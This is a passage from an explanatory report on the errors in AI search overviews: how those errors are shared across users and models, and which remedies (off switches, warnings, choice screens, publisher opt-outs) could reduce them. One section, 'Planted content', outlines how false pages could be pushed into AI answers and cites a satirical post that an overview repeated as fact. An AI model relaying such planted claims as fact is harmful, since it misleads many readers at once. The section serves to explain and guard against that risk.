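Ordinary search can also expose many people to the same errors, because websites copy one another and many readers open the same top result. In Xu and colleagues' sample, the five most common sites supplied 47% of first-page links but only 20% of the links in AI overviews. Those five sites probably include platforms with many authors, so the comparison likely exaggerates how much ordinary results have in common. Still, readers' errors were already somewhat correlated before AI answers, so the effect of overviews is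 only the correlation they add.

### Does everyone get the same answer?

People who ask Google the same question can see different overviews. Xu and colleagues found many queries that trended on more than one day. When a query produced an overview on two successive occasions, the text was identical only 0.06% of the time and the set of cited pages only 0.24%. The news had often changed between searches, which explains some of the difference.

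Grossman and colleagues ran 100 queries twice simultaneously, so the passage of time can't explain the differences between runs. Of all the pages that appeared in either run, an average of 66% appeared in both for overviews, compared with 78% for ordinary results. Changing the device lowered the figure for overviews to 55%. Small edits to the query, such as replacing "what is" with "what's", also changed the sources of overviews more than those of ordinary results. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) repeated queries about consumer products every ten minutes on three AI search services and found that the citations kept changing even though the pages were largely stable.

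But two overviews can differ in wording and sources and still contain the same mistake. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, found that repeated queries often retrieved substantially different sources but produced similarly worded answers. These studies didn't measure whether the error recurs, which is what matters for the thousand people in the example.

An error rate of 9% could arise in several ways. The system could always be wrong on 9% of questions and always right on the rest. It could instead have a 9% chance of error on every answer, in which case a thousand people sharing it would be no different from a thousand people using unrelated sources. Or it could be wrong half the time on 18% of questions and never wrong on the rest, so that if a thousand people asked one of the error-prone questions, about 500 would be misled. Tests that run each query once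 can't distinguish these cases, but researchers could do so by running each query 20 times and grading every answer.

The cause of an error probably affects how often it recurs. If the only pages on a subject are wrong, the model will find them on every run, but if it misreads a good page, it may read that page correctly the next time.

### Would rival assistants help?

People's errors might be less alike if they used different assistants. Researchers call many decision-makers' reliance on the same algorithm *algorithmic monoculture*. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan developed the theory in 2021. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes it as showing that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker, yet their shared failures can leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would.

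Their theory applies to hiring, where an applicant whom one algorithm underrates could be turned away by every employer that uses it. Using different algorithms helps only if they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models do, using two collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. In one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

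Models from the same company had more errors in common. But more accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even when different companies had made them. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Today's assistants are more accurate than most of the models in the study, so they may agree even more on their wrong answers, but that needs testing.

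Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interviews. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had chosen at random, the figure would have been 0.3% (0.75²⁰). Some of that gap is harmless, because accurate models should agree about applicants who don't fit the job. Theoretical work they cite suggests that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because those who get offers have more choice of where to work.

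The comparison with random guessing may exaggerate how alike the models are, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and some questions are hard for everyone. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalyzed the same kind of data, allowing for each question's difficulty. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. The criticism comes from within the field, since Raghavan helped found it and Garg co-wrote the study of correlated errors.

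It doesn't settle the matter, though, because Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model shares a blind spot about a question, the method classifies the question as hard. When they included only OpenAI's models, which are presumably very similar, the correlation almost vanished, then reappeared as they added models from other companies. They conclude that they can't tell from their data whether the models are independent or too similar for the method to detect the correlation.

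For someone seeking a second opinion, the dispute matters less than how often the assistants fail together. Suppose the woman with the headache checks her overview against her brother's answer from ChatGPT, and each assistant is wrong on 9% of questions. Both will be wrong on about 0.8% of questions if their errors are unrelated, but on 9% if they always fail on the same ones. Her risk is the same whether they fail together because the question is hard or because they learned from the same text.

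The 60% figure can't be used to place the true value between 0.8% and 9%, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. Multiple-choice tests also leave out the search step. Grossman and colleagues found that overviews and the Gemini chatbot had only 11% of their sources in common, although Google makes both. Rival assistants may therefore protect users fairly well against an error that comes from one bad page, but less well against a misconception that the models learned in training.

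### Corrections that reach everyone

When many people share one system, a single fix also reaches all of them. The Decoder reported that the error rate in Oumi's test fell from 15% to 9% when Google upgraded the model behind overviews. If overviews appear on 42% of 5 trillion searches a year, the same improvement would remove 126 billion wrong overviews annually without users doing anything. Correcting a myth repeated on thousands of websites would require thousands of people to edit their pages.

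Google can also change how many people see AI answers on a whole subject. *The Rise of AI Search* ran the same queries in 2024 and 2025 and found that the share of Covid queries with an AI answer rose from 1% to 66%. Half of the Covid answers came without links, compared with 8% of answers on other subjects. Aral and his co-authors attribute the increase to a change in US government policy on misinformation, but two snapshots a year apart can't establish the cause, and AI answers were spreading to every subject at the time. Whatever the cause, a central decision that few people outside Google knew about changed what searchers in many countries saw, so any benefit or harm from the answers reached them all at once.

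Google can centrally correct only the errors it knows about, and a fix may be narrow. For example, it removed the liver-test overviews only for the phrases the Guardian had flagged. Small changes in wording can lead an overview to different sources, so a patient who words the question differently could still get a bad answer. A fix also doesn't help people who read the overview before it was corrected and have no reason to search again.

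A good AI answer can also keep readers from seeing a page of bad search results. Pew Research Center (2025) found that government websites made up 6% of the sources in AI summaries and 2% of those in standard results. But later that year, Grossman and colleagues found that AI overviews were less likely than ordinary search to cite government and educational institutions. The two studies used different queries, so the advantage of AI summaries may depend on the subject.

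### Who gets the errors?

A person's share of the errors depends on how often she sees AI answers and how readily she accepts them. The wording of her searches alone can greatly change how often she sees them. If 9% of AI overviews are wrong and overviews appear at the rates Xu and colleagues measured, she will see about six wrong overviews in 100 searches worded as questions and about one in 100 other searches.

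In surveys, younger and more educated adults report seeing the most AI summaries, but acceptance may follow a different pattern. According to *The Rise of AI Search*, adding references to AI answers raised trust more among people with less education and people who didn't work in technology. The burden of errors could therefore fall mainly on educated people who see many summaries, mainly on less educated people who trust the ones they see, or fairly evenly on both. To find out, a study would have to measure exposure and acceptance in the same people. Some readers may also not know that they are reading an AI answer. In the mock-search experiment by Xu, Dash and colleagues, about one participant in five gave the wrong answer when asked whether the page had included an AI summary.

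Exposure to errors also varies by country. *The Rise of AI Search* found that in 2025, overviews appeared on 55% to 70% of its queries in most countries that had them, but on 7.4% in Iceland and none in France or Turkey. A wrong overview about a medicine might therefore reach readers in Britain but not in France.

Errors on obscure subjects may last longest. A false statement about a common painkiller will reach doctors and pharmacists as well as patients, and one of them may report it, whereas an error about a drug that a few hundred people take might never reach anyone who would recognize it as false. Such an error adds almost nothing to a worldwide total, but it could affect a large share of the people who need that drug.

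### Planted content

Because overviews draw on the open web, someone who wants to mislead many people might need to fool only one system. Suppose 100,000 people search for a subject and a page with a false claim appears low in the ordinary results. If one person in a hundred opens it, 1,000 people see the claim, along with the site's name, design and tone. If the overview repeats the claim in a fifth of those searches, 20,000 people see it in Google's neutral prose, alongside links to respectable sites.

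Grossman and colleagues recorded one such accident. In December 2025, hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, they searched for who had won. The overview named Paul. It cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, said he had won. The post was presumably a joke, which readers were more likely to recognize on Facebook than in the overview. The other sources didn't prevent the mistake, perhaps because the fight hadn't happened yet and they had no result to report.

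Someone trying to deceive people would also benefit from questions that people are asking but reliable pages haven't yet answered. Google seems to be cautious about such questions. Its AI Overviews appeared for 4.8% of queries that had started trending within the previous five days and for 12.7% of older ones. NPR looked at deliberate deception more directly and found that AI summaries left false stories from foreign governments unchallenged more often than ordinary search results did.

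Companies already sell *generative engine optimization*, the practice of trying to get a client's pages into AI answers. Grossman and colleagues doubt that it works reliably, because the sources change so much between runs and between assistants. Sielinski found that even with 200 queries, a running magazine's 6% share of citations couldn't be distinguished statistically from a technology site's 9.5%. A propagandist would have the same trouble placing a page and checking whether it worked, but wouldn't need to appear in every answer and could publish hundreds of pages to improve the odds.

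Reliable publishers may also be making this easier. Many large news sites and scientific journals block the crawler that collects material for Gemini. Google says blocking it doesn't affect overviews, but Grossman and colleagues found that overviews were less likely than ordinary search to cite sites that block it. Since July 2026, publishers have also been able to withdraw from Google's AI search features altogether. Doing so protects a publisher's traffic but leaves those features with fewer pages that could contradict a planted claim.

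## Can the effects of a default be reduced, and at what cost?

In late 2026, people can usually get rid of the assistant on a phone or in an office program, but not the AI Overviews in Google Search. Google's own filter works for only one search at a time. On a computer, a browser extension can hide overviews permanently, as one did in Agarwal and Sen's field experiment, but people have to know such extensions exist and be willing to let one read every results page.

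Parents have little more control than anyone else. eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists* reports that they can turn off the Gemini app on a supervised child's account, but that Google documents no setting that removes AI answers and keeps the ordinary results. They can also block Google Search altogether. Common Sense Media (2026) objected to the missing switch in July, when it judged Google's AI search features an unacceptable risk to children. Its stress test doesn't show how often children get a bad answer, and Google told Education Week (2026) that it couldn't reproduce many of the results. Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026) cites a Common Sense Media survey in which 75% of American teens and tweens used AI answers in search results.

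Neither Google nor Microsoft seems to have published how many people use the existing controls, so a rough estimate has to rely on other evidence. In Verasight's poll, 22% of respondents said they would turn AI summaries off for all searches. In Allcott and colleagues' model, about a third of people never think about their search engine. If the same share of those respondents never did so, about 15% of users would turn summaries off with a permanent switch. The real figure could be much lower, because answering a poll takes no effort and companies can hide a setting several menus deep.

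### The Los Angeles school district

A school district can change a default for all its students at once. In August 2026, Google said it had turned on its Gemini chatbot for many students who use Google Classroom, its program for managing schoolwork. Weeks later, the two largest American school districts, New York City and Los Angeles, announced one-year bans on students' use of generative AI. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools and Los Angeles's covers every grade, according to the Associated Press report *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey, 2026).

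Google then reversed its default. Schwartz (2026), in *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools*, quotes Google's November announcement that Gemini and Google Search would both be off for students until school administrators turned them on. But administrators can't turn on Search without its AI features. Chris Phillips, Google's vice president for education, told The New York Times that the two were "deeply integrated" and that students at schools that ban AI would lose Search.

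The Los Angeles school district had already disabled AI Mode on students' devices. On November 13, members of a parents' group, Schools Beyond Screens LA, spoke at a meeting of the school board's AI committee, where board member Kelly Gonez accused Google of trying to "hold school districts hostage", as Merod (2026) reports in *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* By the following Monday, AI Overviews had disappeared from searches on the district's devices.

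The district, which has half a million students, made no announcement but later said it had temporarily suspended overviews to keep students' experiences "age-appropriate and safe". It hasn't explained how it did this. Merod writes that it reportedly used a third-party app, and Ortutay and colleagues also think it probably used an outside tool. Fairfax County in Virginia has reportedly built its own plug-in for the same purpose.

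Google's claim that AI and search can't be separated is hard to accept as a description of what a student sees. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, Google returned no AI overview for more than half of searches, and an extension removed the overviews from the rest without making people less satisfied. Google may mean that its systems now use AI to understand queries and rank pages, which a filter wouldn't change. Keeping the products separate could also be expensive. But hundreds of Google employees signed a petition asking the company to let schools turn off the AI features and keep Search.

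Google has instead announced a pilot of "guided learning", which is meant to take students through a problem step by step rather than give a quick answer. That might help with homework, but it doesn't help a district that wants no AI in its search results.

The Los Angeles block shows that an institution can overcome the inertia that keeps individuals on a default. The district's chief information officer, Jack Kelanic, told the committee that the district could also change its default search engine overnight. But the block applies only to school devices, and a principal told Education Week that nearly all his students already had Gemini on their phones. The block removes correct answers along with wrong ones, and students who found the overviews useful had no more say in it than in Google's original default.

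### What a change to the display has to achieve

Companies could also keep an assistant and change how it presents its answers. A good change would make people less likely to accept wrong answers without making them equally suspicious of right ones.

Suppose 1,000 people each read an overview, and 9% of the overviews are wrong. A design change makes people ten percentage points less likely to accept an overview, whether it is right or wrong. Nine fewer people will then accept a wrong overview, and 91 fewer will accept a right one. The change is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong overview does more than about ten times as much harm as accepting a right one does good.

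Even a change that reduced reliance on right and wrong AI answers alike could improve accuracy, because many people would have found the right answer without the AI. In the shopping experiment that compared AI search with ordinary search, people's accuracy fell about 15 times as much when the AI failed as it rose when the AI succeeded. At that ratio, such a change would improve accuracy if the AI were wrong 9% of the time, but not if it were wrong 3% of the time. This calculation leaves out the time that AI answers save.

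The remedies under discussion act at different points between the assistant and the reader's belief:

| Remedy | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|
| Off switch or school filter | Exposure |
| Answer only on request | Exposure |
| Lower position on the page | Exposure, and perhaps reliance |
| Warnings and confidence labels | Reliance |
| Making people answer first | Reliance |
| Choice screens and contract limits | Which assistant people are exposed to |
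| Opt-outs for publishers | Error, for better or worse |

### Showing the answer only on request

A search page could replace the AI overview with a button that shows it on request. This would probably cut exposure a great deal, since many searches are for a website or a quick fact, and people wouldn't bother to press the button for those.

Making people press a button to see the AI's answer is less likely to protect those who press it than those who don't. In the film-trivia studies, wrong answers did about as much harm when people requested them as when they appeared by default. People also requested most of the wrong answers, evidently because they couldn't tell in advance which questions not to ask the AI.

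Pressing the button takes little effort, but people who want the overviews have to do it often. At the rates in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, a person comes across about 41 overviews in two weeks, so someone who wants half of them would press the button more than 500 times a year. People who don't want the overviews currently have to scroll past them about as often, so which default is fairest depends partly on the size of each group. A setting that remembered each person's preference would spare both groups this repeated effort.

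### Moving the answer down the page

Based on the field experiment, putting the overview below the first few results would probably restore some of the clicks it displaces. Someone who opens an ordinary page has a chance of finding out if the overview is wrong.

But summaries in the middle of the mock search page still persuaded people, and there is no obvious reason why a lower position should reduce the influence of bad answers more than good ones. The extra clicks may not correct many beliefs either, since opening more web pages didn't help people in Yazan and colleagues' study.

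### Warnings and confidence labels

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence saying that AI can make mistakes. Because this warning appears on every answer, it doesn't help readers decide which ones to doubt. If it works at all, it lowers trust in right and wrong answers alike. When Li and Aral tested Google's longer explanation of how overviews work, it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI, so it might even backfire.

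A label that varies with the answer could do better than a general warning. Li and Aral also tested highlighting that showed how confident the AI was in its statements. People became less willing to trust and share the text whether the stated confidence was high or low. The highlighting seems to have reduced trust indiscriminately, as a general warning does, perhaps because any mention of confidence reminds readers that the AI could be wrong.

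The shopping experiment had a more encouraging result. Participants who saw colored highlighting on information that might be incorrect caught the AI's mistakes much more often than those who saw the same answers without it. Most other measures, such as how people searched, hardly changed. The results may differ because Li and Aral asked people to judge text, while the shoppers had to make a decision and could look up a highlighted figure first.

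Labels of this kind depend on the system's ability to detect where it is likely to be wrong. Suppose it puts a warning on 150 of 1,000 overviews, including 60 of the 90 wrong ones. A reader who checks only the labeled overviews could catch two-thirds of the errors with 150 checks. If the labels were random, the same number of checks would catch about 14 errors. Even with good labels, 30 wrong overviews would carry no warning, and readers might trust those more than they would without labels.

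Highlighting also works only on text that is in the overview, and the main weakness that the September 2026 audit found in health answers was missing content. If an overview on ibuprofen leaves out the exception for the woman's blood pressure medicine, there is no sentence to highlight. A label would have to say that the answer could be incomplete, and she would still have to work out what was missing.

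### Making people answer first

People may rely less on an assistant if they have to think before they see its answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several ways to encourage this with 199 people who made nutrition decisions with help from a simulated AI. Some had to make their own decision before they saw the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or click to see it.

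Taken together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that adopted these designs would annoy its users. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't, and those who enjoy it might already need less help.

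The reflective version of BIT's assistant was even less promising. It didn't clearly reduce any bias, and about a third of the people given it quit the survey, though some may have quit because they didn't want to use any assistant.

Answering first suits people who already have an opinion, such as a doctor with a diagnosis in mind or a tutor who knows the student. It doesn't suit most searches. The woman with the headache typed her question because she didn't know the answer, and she would probably switch to another search engine if the page asked her to guess first.

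A milder way to make people think is to show them evidence and let them draw their own conclusions. In the fact-checking study, this helped people when the AI was right and did no clear harm when it was wrong. Of the options here, it comes closest to the goal, but the result is from one study of people whose task was to check facts. A page of evidence without a verdict also resembles the list of links that overviews replaced, and it would lose much of the time that overviews save.

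### Choice screens for assistants

Competition authorities have mostly tried to change which company's product people encounter. In September 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority proposed that Android and Chrome users should choose a search service when they first use the product and be prompted to choose again every year. AI assistants could be among the options if they met technical and security requirements.

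The design avoids some weaknesses of earlier choice screens. According to *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants* (Rijo, 2026), it would have 12 places, and people using Chrome on computers and iPhones couldn't skip it. It also includes a test drive of at least a week. That could matter more than the screen, because in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, trying Bing changed far more people's choice than being asked to choose did.

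Google opposes a UK plan to include AI assistants on search choice screens. OpenAI wants more assistants to qualify, and DuckDuckGo worries that the method for allocating places could favor large AI apps (EconoTimes, *Google Challenges UK Plan to Include AI Assistants on Search Choice Screens*, 2026). The Competition and Markets Authority published these and other responses on October 26 and expects to decide by the end of the year.

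The plan could make things worse for someone who wants fewer AI answers. A person who chooses ChatGPT as her search service will get an AI answer to everything she types into the address bar, whereas Google shows an AI overview for only some searches. But she will have chosen the service and will know that a machine is answering. Someone who wants no AI answers benefits only if one of the 12 services offers search without them and she finds it good enough to give up Google.

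### Limits on default contracts

In September 2025, the judge in the American case against Google, Amit Mehta, barred exclusive contracts for distributing Google Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app. He let Google keep paying for placement, partly because phone makers and browser companies depend on the money, and he declined to require choice screens. He later limited default deals to one year.

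These limits could change which company's assistant opens from the power button on a Samsung phone, but they don't make it more likely that the phone's owner will be asked to choose one. If OpenAI outbid Google next year, owners who never change their settings would get ChatGPT in place of Gemini. That would help them only if ChatGPT were better, and a manufacturer choosing between bids has reason to consider the payment as well as the accuracy. Annual renegotiation does help users in one way, because a manufacturer can drop an assistant that turns out to be unreliable without waiting years for a contract to end.

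The ruling doesn't affect AI Overviews in the same way, because Google doesn't need a contract to put its own summary on its own page.

The European Commission went further on phones in July 2026, when it ordered Google to open Android to rival AI services, according to Euronews' *EU orders Google to open Android to rival AI services* (2026). Better access should make rival assistants more useful to owners who install them, but owners who do nothing will still have the assistant that came with the phone.

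Regulators have opened similar cases over AI assistants in messaging apps. In July 2025, Italy's competition authority began investigating whether Meta had abused its market power by adding its assistant to WhatsApp without users asking for it. The case is unusual because it addresses the complaint users themselves made about the assistant's colored circle, that they never requested it. That December, the European Commission opened a separate case over terms that kept rival AI companies from offering their chatbots on WhatsApp. Those competitors could win without users gaining a way to remove the circle.

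### Opt-outs for publishers

Regulators' action on AI Overviews has so far done more for websites than for readers. In June 2026, the CMA ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI features in search and gave it nine months to make all the changes. Google planned to test its opt-out setting for site owners in Britain before offering it worldwide, according to Engadget's *Google will allow websites to exclude themselves from AI search results*.

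The European Commission is still investigating. It asked publishers whether Google's new setting was useful to them, with answers due by August 28 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use*). Five French publishers' groups then complained to the Commission in October, with evidence from the launch of overviews in France on July 22. Fines could reach 10% of Google's global annual revenue (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*).

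If publishers opt out, the model could have weaker pages to draw on. But if the threat of opting out makes Google pay for good reporting, the answers could improve. The order is too recent to know which effect is larger.

The British order also requires Google to attribute content with clear links, which the CMA says will boost consumer trust. Clearer links will help the few readers who check them, but the rest may become more confident whether or not the answer is right, since even broken links raised trust in Li and Aral's experiment.

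The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) also obliges Google to give publishers detailed figures on how people engage with their content in AI features. This part of the order could be more useful in the long run because, if publishers shared the figures, researchers could see how often people open cited sources in ordinary use, including on phones, which the field experiment left out.

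### The case for keeping the default

Removing AI answers from the search page would also do harm. If Google made overviews opt-in, some people who read them but don't use chatbots would never turn them on, including people who would have learned something useful. In Fernández-Pichel and colleagues' tests, language models answered more health questions correctly than search engines did, so some of these people would get worse answers from the ordinary results.

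Requiring people to opt in doesn't always keep them away. AI Mode started as an opt-in feature and still gained a very large audience, though Google helped by giving it its own tab. The people most likely to turn on AI overviews are probably those who already use AI, so an opt-in rule would widen the gap between them and everyone else, much as voluntary pension plans leave out employees who would have been glad to save.

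Forcing everyone to use something else can also do more harm than good. Allcott and colleagues simulated making Bing the default in every browser and found that users would be worse off. Similarly, if a regulator removed overviews and left each user to restore them, people who like them could lose out.

A permanent off switch would avoid most of these drawbacks. People who do nothing would keep the overviews, and people who dislike them could turn them off once instead of at every search. The switch would lower exposure only for those who use it, so it would do little about errors that readers never notice. But schools and employers could use it for everyone on their devices, without needing an outside filter that might stop working whenever Google redesigned the page.

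Google could also ask people, after a few weeks of use, whether they want to keep the overviews. By then they would know whether they found the answers convenient, and those who had meant to turn them off would be reminded. The drawback is one more screen to dismiss. Their choice would also be a poor guide to accuracy, because people who believed a wrong answer would have no reason to object to it.

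Reducing the errors themselves is up to Google, which can improve the model or withhold overviews on subjects where they often fail. Withholding them requires no effort from readers, but it also removes useful answers, even in medicine. Overviews did well on emergencies in the September audit. A rule that removed all medical overviews would protect the woman with the headache from a bad answer about ibuprofen, but someone who typed in the symptoms of a stroke would no longer see the overview's advice to call an ambulance.
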